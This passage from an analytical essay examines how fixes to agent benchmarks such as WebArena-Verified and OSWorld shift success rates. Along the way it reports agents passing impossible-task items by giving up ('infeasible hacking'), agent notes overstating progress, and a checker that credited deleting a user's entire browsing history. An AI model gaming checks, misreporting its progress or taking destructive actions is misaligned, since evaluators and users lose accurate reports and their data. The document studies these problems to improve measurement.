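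The paper gives the 134 tasks as 58.5% of the reviewed tasks and "20.0% for all tasks". "All tasks" here must mean the 684, since 134 is 19.6% of 684 but 16.5% of the full 812. Miyai and colleagues conclude that scores on WebArena would get stuck at around 80%.

That ceiling is rough. Nobody in this review checked the 455 tasks that at least one agent passed, and some of those passes may have been false. Some of the 59 marking faults also depend on how an agent words its reply, so a terse agent might get through. And 58.5% is certainly not WebArena's general error rate, because a task that defeats three agents is more likely than most to be faulty. Dong and colleagues found a lower rate in their own audit, where 21.7% of the WebArena failures were false. (Miyai and colleagues also had a new benchmark to introduce, which is some incentive to find fault with the old one.)

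Even so, a single correction wouldn't work, because its size would depend on the agent's ability. If someone repaired all 134 tasks, an agent able to do 15% of them would gain 20 tasks, or 2.9 points on the 684. An agent able to do 80% would gain 107 tasks, or 15.6 points. Miyai and colleagues likewise think the errors mattered little when agents were poor and became serious as agents improved. When they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in BrowserGym, the three got similar scores on WebArena but 23.1%, 36.8% and 48.3% on the new tasks. The new tasks also require more counting and memory, so cleaner marking can't explain all of that spread.

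### How WebArena-Verified marks task 108

In task 108, the agent has to find the number of successful orders in an online shop for each month from January to May 2023. In the original WebArena test, it replies in plain text. In WebArena-Verified, it has to reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with separate fields for the type of work (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), the outcome and the data itself.

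In ServiceNow's sample run, the agent reports that it retrieved information successfully and lists 12 orders for "Jan", 7 for "Feb", 5 for "March", 9 for "April" and 5 for "May". The checker converts the months to full lower-case names and the counts to plain numbers, a step called normalisation, then compares the result with the stored answer. All five pairs match, so the task scores 1. The checker has similar rules for dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. It uses no AI model, so the same reply always gets the same mark.

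The run record also includes a network log, which lists the browser's requests to the website and the responses it got. For task 108, the checker ignores this log and accepts any reply with the right numbers. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* explains that every task has exactly one check on the agent's reply, while checks on the log are optional and mostly used when the agent has to go to a page or change something. For task 44, "Open my todos page", the checker searches the log for a request to the to-do page on the code-hosting site.

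A check based on a log of requests is much less sensitive to a page's layout than the original checkers, which often looked for particular page elements. But ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* lists things a log can't confirm, such as whether certain text appears on a page or how the page looks. A log check can also be stricter about the agent's route. In one example from that guide, the agent has to reach a product page from the search results, so an agent that typed in the product's address would fail.

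The form also catches some false passes. Under the old rules, an agent asked to find a piece of information could sometimes pass just by ending on the right page, even if it had misunderstood the task or run out of steps. Now it also has to report the right type of work and a successful outcome.

ServiceNow made a similar change to the tasks that are meant to be impossible. The correct reply used to be "N/A", and ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* argues that an agent could get credit for that reply after barely looking. The agent must now choose a specific status code, such as "not found", "permission denied" or "action not allowed". ServiceNow reasons that a guess among M codes has a 1 in M chance of being right, which would be 20% with the five codes it lists.

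That is probably optimistic, because the codes aren't equally plausible. An agent that doesn't search for a shop's phone number will naturally guess "not found". The codes also create a new way to fail. An agent might investigate properly, find that the site doesn't allow an action, and still lose the mark for reporting "permission denied" where the task expects "action not allowed", even though the old "N/A" would have passed.

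### Tasks that became different tasks

ServiceNow also changed what agents have to do. Task 107 comes from the same template as task 108 and covers May to December 2022. Its instruction now ends with a request for a list whose entries each have "month" and "count" fields. The addition specifies the answer's format but doesn't help the agent find the orders.

Task 10 changed a little more. It asked for the full address of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted "full address" differently. The new version asks only for each airport's name, state and zip code. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a description of the new data format, takes its example of a troublesome reply from an agent on the public leaderboard. That agent gave a long address for Buffalo-Niagara airport but left out Niagara Falls International, which is in the new sample answer, so formatting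 wasn't the reply's only problem.

Some revisions replaced the original question with a new one. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives the example of a task that used to read "What are the main criticisms of this product? Please extract the relevant sentences." It now reads "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product."

The new question is far easier to mark, but it requires the agent to filter by rating and copy titles, whereas the old one required it to read the reviews and decide which complaints were important. A four-star review might contain the most useful criticism of the product, and a one-star review might be titled "Terrible". If an agent failed the old task and passes the new one, it would be wrong to conclude either that the old checker wrongly failed it or that the repair gave it an unearned mark, because the two tasks are different.

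Similarly, in OSWorld, XLANG Lab's annotators had labelled a request to change the background in the code editor VS Code as impossible, but agents managed it with an extension. If the instruction permits only built-in features, the right response is still to report that the task is impossible, so the same response would pass under one wording and fail under the other.

### What "11% fewer" could mean

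*WebArena Verified* reports that the new release reduced false failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent evaluated. The abstract doesn't specify what the 11% is a share of, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on that.

Suppose an agent fails 500 of the 812 tasks and 100 of those failures are false. If the 11% refers to the false failures, 11 of them disappear and the agent's success rate rises by 1.4 points. If it refers to all recorded failures, 55 disappear and the rate rises by 6.8 points. If it refers to all tasks, 89 disappear and the rate rises by 11 points. The first reading fits the wording best, but the possible corrections differ eightfold in this example, so the 11% figure is too ambiguous to use for correcting old scores.

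The figure also leaves out false passes, which the new release removes as well. *Environment Maps* (2026), which tested agents on WebArena's sites, compared WebArena-Verified's checkers with custom ones like those in the original WebArena. The custom checkers wrongly passed some tasks in which the agent made formatting errors or invented things. An agent with many such passes could score lower on WebArena-Verified, even with fewer false failures.

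### Revision numbers, checksums and stored runs

Each WebArena-Verified result file includes the task's revision number, which goes up whenever someone changes the task. (Task 108 is on revision 2 in the sample file.) The file also includes two checksums, one for the checker code and one for the task data. A checksum is a string of characters computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the contents produces a different string. If two results have the same pair of checksums, the testers used the same tasks and the same marking.

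A checksum shows that the data changed, but not whether the change matters. ServiceNow's *Updating WebArena-Verified Data* gives the example of correcting "Telll me the grand total of invoice" to "Tell me". Removing that one letter would change the data checksum, as would rewriting a hundred tasks. The revision numbers identify which tasks changed, and the public edit history shows the exact wording before and after. ServiceNow also keeps a copy of the original WebArena tasks next to its own for reference.

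The stored runs make later corrections to the benchmark easier to handle. Scoring in the original WebArena often required inspecting the website after the agent had finished, so a tester who had since reset the site could no longer check the result. WebArena-Verified needs only the agent's reply and the network log. If ServiceNow found a mistake in the stored order counts for task 108, anyone who had kept those two files could rescore the old run without restarting the shopping site.

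The labels don't cover everything that affects a score. The sample result file doesn't record the version of the website copies, which have changed. According to the package page for *WebArena Verified*, ServiceNow released new copies in February 2026 that are up to 92% smaller and log the agent in automatically, and it has fixed several known faults in the sites. Two agents could therefore have matching checksums even if one used a faulty site and the other a repaired one. The file also doesn't record the harness, so the step limit could differ too.

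Ordinary version numbers are less reliable than the checksums. The sample file gives the software version as 2.0.0, but ServiceNow's Python package is numbered 1.2.3. The benchmark registry CUBE offers a repackaged *WebArena Verified* as version 1.0.0, which is the wrapper's version number. Someone who reports a score on "version 1.0.0" could mean that wrapper or ServiceNow's first data format.

### One name, several tests

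Names can be ambiguous even when developers work this hard to make them clear. ServiceNow offers a smaller set of difficult tasks, WebArena Verified Hard, for people who can't afford to run all 812. The paper's abstract says the set has 137 tasks and cuts the cost of testing by 83%, which matches 137 out of 812. But ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, the guide to the downloadable set, gives its size as 258 tasks, which would cut the number of tasks by only 68%.

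The guide explains how ServiceNow chose the 258 tasks. The team estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents, then took up to three of the hardest tasks from each category, or two if agents found the category easy. It included all 48 tasks that involve more than one site and left out map-only tasks because of "contamination issues". Although the set is called "Hard", only 48.1% of its tasks have a predicted success rate of 20% or less, ServiceNow's own threshold for a hard task. An agent could score quite differently on these 258 tasks than on the 137, and a reader who sees only "WebArena Verified Hard" can't tell which set the tester used.

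ServiceNow's *Subset Manager* describes a tool that gives every subset its own checksum, so testers can identify the subset they used by reporting its checksum. For these two sets, reporting the number of tasks would be enough to tell them apart.

The full set can vary as well. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks because its researchers couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need. *Environment Maps* leaves out the Wikipedia tasks because of a shortage of human demonstrations. Both papers disclose the omissions, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) names the ServiceNow release and explains why it uses that release instead of the original. But a later table that lists the scores under one heading can hide these differences.

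The same set of runs can produce two success rates, depending on how the results are averaged. *WebArena Verified* recommends averaging within each template and then across templates, so that a template with many tasks doesn't dominate the score. If an agent passes all four tasks from one template and fails the only task from another, it scores 80% by task and 50% by template.

"OSWorld-Verified" is more confusing still. XLANG Lab's files have changed under that name since July 2025. HUD, the evaluation company that had reported faults to the lab, also distributes a dataset and a subset that are both called OSWorld-Verified. A score with this label might therefore come from any of these three sources. Anyone comparing two such scores should find out where the task files came from and how many tasks each tester ran.

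An agent can have very different scores under the same benchmark name. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Operator on their revised version of WebVoyager. It scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported. The live websites may also have changed between the tests, so the revision isn't necessarily responsible for the whole gap.

### What it costs to keep versions apart

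If each version is a separate test, each has a short history. WebArena results go back to 2023, but ServiceNow scheduled WebArena-Verified's public release for December 2025. A chart restricted to OSWorld-Verified starts in July 2025 and omits the period when the best agents' scores rose from about 12%. Smaller sets, such as the 165-task WebArena-Lite, divide the record further. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a separate human audit of that set.

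Testers rarely have a reason to fill in the missing years by running old agents on the new versions. Developers want to know how their latest agents compare with the competition, and few people will pay to test a model from 2023 that nobody uses any more. Rescoring old runs offline doesn't solve this, because runs from the original WebArena generally lack the structured replies and network logs that the new checkers need.

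Testers may not even be able to run the agent. Miyai and colleagues wanted to include OpenAI's Operator in their tests, but it couldn't make a secure connection to their copies of the WebArena sites. For GPT-4o, they chose the May 2024 version because other researchers had found that newer ones tended to stop too early. A tester who ran "GPT-4o" today without checking the version could be testing a different agent from the one on the old leaderboard.

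Old agents might also do worse on the new version for reasons unrelated to browsing. ServiceNow defends the JSON format by saying that modern language models rarely have trouble producing it. That may well be true, but a model from 2023 could find the right order counts and still be marked wrong for a misplaced bracket. Its new score would then make later progress in using websites look greater than it was.

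Applying this view strictly would mean starting a new series of scores every time ServiceNow corrected a typo. To avoid this, someone has to decide which changes are big enough to matter. Reading the edits helps, but the surest way to tell is to score an unchanged agent on both versions, which is also necessary for joining the two series.

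## How far a repair moves the score of an unchanged agent

If the same agent is run with the same settings before and after a benchmark is repaired, any change in its score must come from the repair or from chance. People who think repairs inflate progress would expect the score to jump. So would people who think repairs uncover hidden ability, but they would consider the higher score the correct one. People who treat each version as a separate test would expect scores to change by different amounts for different agents, and perhaps to fall for some.

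Clean comparisons of this kind are scarce, so it helps to work out first what a repair ought to do.

### The arithmetic of a repair

Let *b* be the share of a benchmark's tasks that are broken, and *p* the share of the working tasks that an agent passes. Before the repair, the agent can only pass working tasks, so its score is (1 − *b*)*p*. After the repair its score is *p*, assuming it passes the mended tasks at the same rate as the others. The gain is the difference between the two:

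*p* − (1 − *b*)*p* = *bp*

Take *b* = 0.10, which is about the error rate that Epoch AI found in OSWorld. An agent that passes 15% of working tasks goes from 13.5% to 15%, a gain of 1.5 points. An agent that passes 70% goes from 63% to 70%, a gain of 7 points. The gap between them grows from 49.5 points to 55, even though neither agent has changed. (In relative terms, both scores rise by the same ninth.)

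The formula also works for checkers that are too strict. If they reject one correct run in ten, an agent loses a tenth of the passes it earned, and repairing the checkers restores those passes.

The formula works less well for rewritten instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reworded OSWorld's tasks, GPT-5 gained far more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had started from a higher score. The formula predicts a larger gain for the stronger agent. Perhaps Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already guessing what the vague instructions meant, and so had less to gain from clearer ones.

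False passes pull the other way. Let *f* be the share of an agent's real failures on working tasks that the checkers wrongly pass. The old score is then (1 − *b*)(*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)), and a repair that fixes both kinds of error changes it by:

*bp* − (1 − *b*)*f*(1 − *p*)

If *f* is 3%, the 70% agent still gains 6.2 points, but the 15% agent now loses 0.8. The weaker agent fails more often, so it gets more unearned passes from lax checkers. With these numbers, an agent gains from the repair only if it passes more than about 21% of working tasks. A thorough repair could therefore lower the scores of early agents while raising those of later ones.

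Zhu and colleagues use a different formula in an appendix on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. In a sample of 500 BIRD tasks, 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. They assume that a wrong reference answer always reverses the verdict, whether it was a pass or a fail. If a share *e* of the references is wrong, the corrected score is *e* + (1 − 2*e*) times the recorded one. With *e* = 0.10, the correction raises a weak agent's score from 15% to 22% and lowers a strong agent's from 70% to 66%.

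That seems unlikely for computer use. If an agent fails most tasks, including one with a faulty checker, it most likely couldn't do that task anyway. The *bp* formula is more plausible here, but only for benchmarks where most errors count against the agent, which has to be checked for each benchmark.

### The same agents on both versions of OSWorld

*GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) provides the most useful paired scores, with results for four agents on both versions of OSWorld. The GTA1 agent uses a general model, such as o3, to suggest several possible next actions and pick the best, and a smaller model to work out where on the screen to click. The table below gives the four pairs, followed by some well-known agents with a score on only one version.

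| Agent | Step limit | Original OSWorld (%) | OSWorld-Verified (%) | Change (points) | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 100 | 45.2 | 53.1 | +7.9 | Developers on the original; maintainers report the same Verified score |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 41.4 | 45.8 | +4.4 | Not stated |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9 | 27.4 | +0.5 | Not stated |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 41.8 | −0.7 | Not stated |
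| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28.0 | – | – | Not stated |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent (GPT-4o) | 200 | 38.1 | – | – | Not stated |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent (o3) | 200 | 42.9 | – | – | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | – | 43.9 | – | Maintainers |

The average change across the four pairs is 3 points, but the changes vary widely. GTA1 gained almost 8 points, while the larger UI-TARS model lost a little. XLANG Lab reports 40.0% for UI-TARS on the repaired version. If that figure is for the same model, the loss is 2.5 points, which is more than the table shows.

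If the repair were the only change and the *bp* formula held, every pair of scores would imply the same share of broken tasks. GTA1's scores imply that about 15% of the original tasks were broken, Agent S2's nearly 10%, the small UI-TARS model's about 2%, and the large one's less than zero. So either the repair affected these agents very differently or other things changed too.

Other things changed too, including the machines and, for some agents, the software around them. The 53.1% for GTA1 matches the lab's rerun, so the two GTA1 scores may well come from different testers on different machines. Savarese and colleagues also don't say which scores include the eight optional Google Drive tasks, which can change a score by more than a point.

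The GTA1 paper also shows how much the harness can affect a score when the tasks stay the same. On the original OSWorld, GTA1 scored 41.3% with a limit of 50 steps and one suggested action at a time, and 45.2% with 100 steps and eight suggestions to choose from. This 3.9-point gain, without any repair, is nearly as large as Agent S2's gain between versions.

Chance alone could also make two runs of the same agent differ by up to 7 points, given about 360 tasks and a success rate near 50%. This is a worst-case 95% range, which treats every task as a coin toss. Agents reliably pass some tasks and reliably fail others, so the real range is narrower, but measuring it takes repeated runs. Only GTA1's gain falls outside the worst-case range.

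The drop for UI-TARS-1.5 is surprising, because Zhu and colleagues had found that website changes were lowering UI-TARS's score in OSWorld's Chrome section, so repairing those tasks should have raised it. One possible explanation is that ByteDance, which makes UI-TARS, got its 42.5% while most of the websites still worked. The repair would then have restored the conditions of the earlier test, and no gain would be expected. That would be consistent with XLANG Lab's argument that the repairs reversed decay in the benchmark.

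Or ByteDance may have changed some tasks before testing, as XLANG Lab says some testers did. In that case, the "original" score would already include some of the benefit of a repair. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The two agents that gained most rely on a general model, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, to plan their actions, whereas ByteDance trained the UI-TARS models specifically to operate computers. General models may make better use of clearer instructions, but this is only a guess based on four pairs, two of them from the same family.

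Two scores reported for the same agent may not isolate the effect of the repair. Jedi-7B scored 27.0% on the original OSWorld and 51.0% on OSWorld-Verified, both with 100 steps, but the 24-point difference can't be attributed to the repair alone because the planner also changed, from GPT-4o to o3. Changing the planner can affect the score as much as changing the benchmark version. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 in GTA1 raised its score on OSWorld-Verified from 53.1% to 61.0%, a gain of 7.9 points, the same as its gain between versions.

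The best reading of the table is that the July 2025 revision, together with the changes of machine and tester that came with it, moved these agents' scores by anything from a small loss to about 8 points. It doesn't support adding a fixed number of points to every old score. (How much of the total rise on OSWorld this could explain is a separate calculation, because the early agents were much weaker than these.)

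### Reviewing the runs that failed

An audit avoids some of these problems. Reviewers identify wrong verdicts in existing runs, so the agent, the harness and any randomness in the run stay the same.

Repairing the 13 broken Chrome tasks that Zhu and colleagues report would raise an agent's score on the whole of the original OSWorld by at most 3.5 points, and only if the agent then passed all 13. An agent that passes 40% of its tasks would be expected to pass about five of them, which would add 1.4 points. Broken websites alone therefore can't explain GTA1's gain.

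Dong and colleagues found ten wrong verdicts among 57 failures on OSWorld-Verified, eight of them false failures and two from broken tasks. These errors indicate how much another repair might add to an agent's score.

An agent with a recorded score of 60% has failed 40% of the tasks. If 10 in 57 of those failures are wrong, the correction is 40 × 10/57, or 7.0 points, which would bring the score to about 67%. With a sample of 57 failures, the 95% interval for the correction is 3.9 to 11.7 points, so the corrected score could be between about 64% and 72%. Counting only the eight false failures reduces the correction to 5.6 points. That may be the fairer figure, since nobody knows whether the agents would have passed the two broken tasks if those tasks had worked.

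The interval accounts only for the small number of runs, not for how they were chosen. Dong and colleagues took 20 failures from each of three agents and set three of the 60 aside to practise on. They rotated through the applications when choosing, so an application with few failures counted for about as much as one with many. They warn that their figures for individual benchmarks are not precise estimates.

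It also doesn't allow for disagreement between reviewers. Two AI models and two groups of people all labelled the same 104 runs, drawn from all five benchmarks in the study. These were meant to be hard cases, as they included every run on which the two models had disagreed. One of the AI models, a version of Claude Sonnet, judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. The AI models' judgments also depended on the evidence they had. When Dong and colleagues took away the screenshots, one model's count of false failures fell from 14 to 8 and the other's from 10 to 6.

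A second audit gives a similar result, though. Cui and colleagues found 34 false failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, about 21% of the agent's recorded failures, compared with 17.5% in Dong and colleagues' sample. The two teams reviewed different agents and used different methods, so the agreement is fairly reassuring.

Neither percentage can be applied to every agent. Suppose checkers reject a tenth of correct runs. An agent that really completes 20% of tasks is recorded at 18%, and only 2 of its 82 failures per hundred tasks are false. An agent that completes 70% is recorded at 63%, and 7 of its 37 failures are false, or 19%. One that completes 90% is recorded at 81%, and nearly half of its failures are false. As agents improve, checker errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if the checkers don't change, so an audit of 2026 agents can't be used directly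 to correct scores from 2024.

### The same model with four different corrections

The most thorough review of failures on WebArena is *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. It ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of this smaller set in four settings, and people then reviewed every recorded failure. The settings differed in whether the agent was limited to 15 or 25 steps and whether it had written guidance on how to do the task. In all four, the agent had a memory aid that recorded what it had done so far.

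The reviewers changed a failure to a pass only if the run clearly met the request and the checker had rejected it for something like formatting or an overly exact text match. They gave most weight to the state of the website, then to the screenshots. The agent's notes couldn't outweigh either, which matters because the agent sometimes wrote that it had nearly finished when it had missed a click or hadn't saved a form.

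They recovered between 9 and 14 tasks per setting, which raised the score by 5.45 to 8.49 points. These tasks made up about 10% of all recorded failures. The checkers had rejected about one in five of the runs that actually succeeded.

Dong and colleagues estimated a rate about twice that 10% for WebArena, based on 5 false failures out of 23. But the 95% interval for such a small sample runs from about 10% to 42%, so the two audits don't really conflict.

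The corrections also changed the comparison between settings. Without written guidance, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks with 15 steps but only 43 with 25, so allowing more steps seemed to hurt. After the review, the figures were almost the same, at 58 and 57. With 15 steps, the agent had originally passed 49 tasks both with and without guidance. After the review, the figures were 61 with guidance and 58 without.

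A single correction would not suit even one model, because the size of the correction depends on the harness. For GPT-5.5, it varied by 3 points between harnesses on the same 165 tasks with the same checkers. One possible reason is that an agent with more steps has more chances to reach the right state and then lose credit by giving an unnecessary extra answer, which was one of the causes the reviewers found.

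Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in ServiceNow's software, where checkers read records directly from the database. (With 24 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.) Unlike WebArena's checkers, those of AssistantBench, which uses the open web, rejected no correct answers in the sample. But 5 of its 23 failures were due to problems with the tasks that better marking would not have fixed, such as a search engine that no longer worked.

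### Reviewing the runs that passed

Both of these 2026 audits examined only failures, so they could find reasons to raise a score but not to lower it. Their figures are estimates of how much a repair would add if every recorded pass were correct.

That assumption seems reasonable for OSWorld-Verified, where Cui and colleagues found no false passes among about 200. It is less safe for WebArena, where Zhu and colleagues estimated that loose marking overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. One task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the AI model that marked the task accepted an agent's reply of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. The same kind of marking also passed an empty reply on tasks where the correct answer is "N/A".

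If those percentages are percentage points, subtracting them from the gains in the WebArena-Lite audit leaves a net rise of between zero and 7 points. This estimate is very rough because the two studies used different agents and tasks, but it shows that a large correction to the failures needn't change the score much.

False passes are a bigger problem on benchmarks where an AI model does all the marking. AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025) is useful for comparing rule-based and AI marking because it contains human experts' verdicts on 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Dong and colleagues took their web runs from it. The WebArena-Lite audit cites it as evidence that rule-based checkers can miss successful runs. AI judges had the opposite fault. None reached 70% precision, so the experts had failed at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed.

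Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, studied this fault in more detail in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They built an AI judge called the Universal Verifier, which writes its criteria from the task alone so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, uses them to rate the run on that criterion, and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A reasonable user is supposed to forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty the user didn't ask for.

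Three judges graded two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, that humans also graded. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, the benchmark of live websites, passed 45% of the runs that humans judged failures in one set and 60% in the other. WebJudge, a later design, passed 22% and 40%, and the Universal Verifier passed 1% and 8%.

They then rescored existing runs by Fara-7B and an agent based on GPT-5, so the whole change in score comes from the marking.

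| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own judge (%) | Universal Verifier (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6 | 37.9 | −36.7 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6 | 71.0 | −19.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2 | 15.8 | −16.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0 | 48.6 | −13.4 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6 | 23.2 | −16.4 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5 | 39.9 | −22.6 |

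These changes are all decreases, and they are far larger than any in the OSWorld table. On WebVoyager, the gap between the two agents grows from 16 points to 33, because the weaker agent had more failures that a lenient judge could wrongly count as successes. On WebTailBench, however, the stronger agent's score falls more.

The formula with *f* doesn't allow for that, because it assumes a checker is equally lenient towards every agent. In these results, the benchmarks' own judges passed a larger share of GPT-5's failures than of Fara-7B's on all three benchmarks. A capable agent's failures probably look more like successes. It may reach the right page, fill in nearly everything and report confidently that it has finished, and such a run is harder to recognise as a failure than one that never leaves the home page.

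The Universal Verifier's scores may understate an agent's true success rate. On the human-labelled sets, it almost never passed a bad run, but it rejected about a third of the runs that people had counted as successes. If its error rates were the same on WebVoyager, Fara-7B's real success rate would be about 49% to 55%, well below the 74.6% from the benchmark's own judge but well above the Universal Verifier's 37.9%.

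Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from pass to fail. They may have noticed real mistakes they had missed, or deferred to a detailed explanation. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful, and would have failed eight of them under their own rules.

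Changing the AI model inside a judge can move scores too. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, the share of failed runs it passed fell from 45% to 10% on one set, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. For an agent that actually completes half of its tasks, this change would lower the recorded score from about 60% to 33%. A benchmark's maintainers could cause a similar drop with a routine model update, even if they left the tasks unchanged.

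For similar reasons, replacing OSWorld's scripts with an AI judge would change the scores of unchanged agents. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that an AI judge working from images passed 27.9% of the failed runs on OSWorld and rejected 25% of the successful ones. At those rates, an agent that completes 20% of the tasks would score about 37%, and one that completes 80% would score about 66%. The gap between them would shrink by more than half. Checkers written automatically for each task did only slightly better, passing 25.9% of the failed runs.

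### When stricter marking rejects correct answers

A revision can also lower a score by adding a requirement that has little to do with the task. For example, WebArena-Verified requires replies in JSON, which not every agent can handle. ServiceNow's figure of about 11% fewer false failures came from one baseline agent that presumably could.

In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on runs from automatically built copies of websites and tested it on WebArena-Verified. The trained model passed 39 (12.0%) of the 325 tasks that ask the agent to find information. When they rescored the same replies without checking whether the JSON was correct, it passed 105 (32.3%).

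The format caused 66 replies to fail. That makes a 20-point difference for the same agent with the same answers, more than twice the largest change in the OSWorld table. ServiceNow's defence of the format may hold for the largest models, but this 2026 model lost most of its passes because of it.

Whether those losses are false failures depends on what the benchmark is for. A misplaced bracket is a real failure if another program will read the agent's reply, but not if a person wants to know how many orders a shop received in March. The original WebArena accepted plain text, so someone who moved this agent from the old version to the new one could easily conclude that it had become worse at finding information.

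The format may even have made an improvement from training look like a decline. Before training, the model passed 20.75% of the information tasks under the strict rules, so training seems to have lowered its score by almost 9 points. The trained model's score of 32.3% under the relaxed rules suggests that it might instead have become better at finding answers and worse at formatting them. But the researchers didn't rescore the untrained model's replies under the relaxed rules, so the 32.3% has no fair baseline.

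## What removing or replacing tasks does to a success rate

Some revisions change the list of tasks rather than repairing a checker or a website. Maintainers and developers drop tasks, replace them or publish a smaller selection, and any of these changes can raise or lower an agent's score even if every verdict on the remaining tasks stays the same.

If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and the maintainers delete ten broken tasks that it failed, its success rate rises from 60% to 66.7% (60 of 90). An agent that passed 20 of the original 100 and also failed those ten rises from 20% to 22.2%. Both scores rise by a ninth, so the agents keep their order, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 44.4 percentage points.

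Repairing the ten tasks would have the same effect as deleting them if the agents passed the repaired tasks at the same rate as the others. Deleting them relies on this assumption, which repairing them would test. If the repaired tasks turned out to be unusually hard, the stronger agent would score less than 66.7%.

More generally, suppose an agent passes *k* of *N* tasks, including *j* of the *r* tasks that are later removed. Its new score is (*k* − *j*)/(*N* − *r*). This is higher than the old score if the agent did worse on the removed tasks than on the whole benchmark, and lower if it did better. Removing the same tasks can therefore raise one agent's score and lower another's.

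### Tasks that an agent passes by giving up

Some benchmark tasks are intentionally infeasible, and an agent passes them by saying that they can't be done. A weak agent may do much better on these than on feasible tasks. They make up 8.1% of OSWorld, and *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) reports results on them separately for two agents. One agent, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, passed 4.4% of the 339 feasible tasks (about 15) and 86.7% of the 30 infeasible ones (26), so nearly two-thirds of its passes were on infeasible tasks.

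The other agent, PC Agent-E, is the same model after training on 312 human demonstrations that the researchers expanded with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It passed 10.9% of the feasible tasks and 63.3% of the infeasible ones. On the whole benchmark, training raised the success rate by about a third, from 11.1% to 14.9%. When the infeasible tasks are removed, the rate more than doubles, from 4.4% to 10.9%.

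He and colleagues call this "infeasible hacking", although Qwen may just give up easily rather than exploit anything. Checking how often it also declared feasible tasks impossible would help show which explanation is right.

Removing the infeasible tasks may raise a strong agent's score. An agent that passes 80% of OSWorld's feasible tasks and half of the infeasible ones would score 77.6% on the full set and 80% without the infeasible tasks, while Qwen drops from 11.1% to 4.4%. The gap between the two grows by 9 points. Dropping these tasks partway through a trend would therefore make progress look faster, even though it lowers some scores.

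Some tasks that OSWorld labeled infeasible could be done. Besides the VS Code background that agents changed with an extension, XLANG Lab found tasks that its annotators had marked as impossible because they hadn't thought of using a second program. For example, an agent can't download a certain image from within GIMP, but it can use another program if the instruction only says to download the image. Another task asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it is unavailable, and it's unclear whether the agent should report success or say that the task is infeasible.

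If the lab accepts the workaround, an agent can no longer pass the task by giving up, so its result on that task can change in either direction even though the number of tasks stays at 369. The lab's announcement doesn't say how many tasks changed category.

WebArena has the same problem with its "N/A" tasks, which an empty reply could pass under the original marking. A developer's prompt can also affect scores on these tasks. In its January 2025 tests, OpenAI told its agent to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible, but to give a number when asked for a count that turned out to be zero, so that it wouldn't give up on a question whose answer was 0. An agent without these hints could easily do worse on the same tasks.

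### WindowsAgentArena-V2

He and colleagues removed all the infeasible tasks from WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark like OSWorld but for Windows, on which they had first tested PC Agent-E. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) reports 154 tasks in the original benchmark. The revised version, WindowsAgentArena-V2, has 141, all taken from the original.

They argued that an agent can get full marks on infeasible tasks by always issuing FAIL, while a feasible task takes a series of correct steps but counts the same. They also thought that agents were still so poor at feasible tasks that it made sense to concentrate on those.

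One objection to removing impossible tasks is that users do ask for impossible things, and an agent that carries on anyway can do damage. He and colleagues call the removal a temporary solution and suggest that a future benchmark could check the agent's reasons for giving up. ServiceNow's status codes in WebArena-Verified are a step towards such a check.

V2 made other changes at the same time. The original didn't reset the virtual machine between tasks, so an agent's actions in one task could affect the next. V2 restores a clean snapshot each time. It also checks that each task has started properly and retries up to three times if it hasn't, which cut the rate of failed starts from 10–30% to below 5%. V2 corrects some checkers too. One task was to clear the user's YouTube history to make other entries easier to find, and the old checker gave full marks to agents that deleted the entire browsing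 history.

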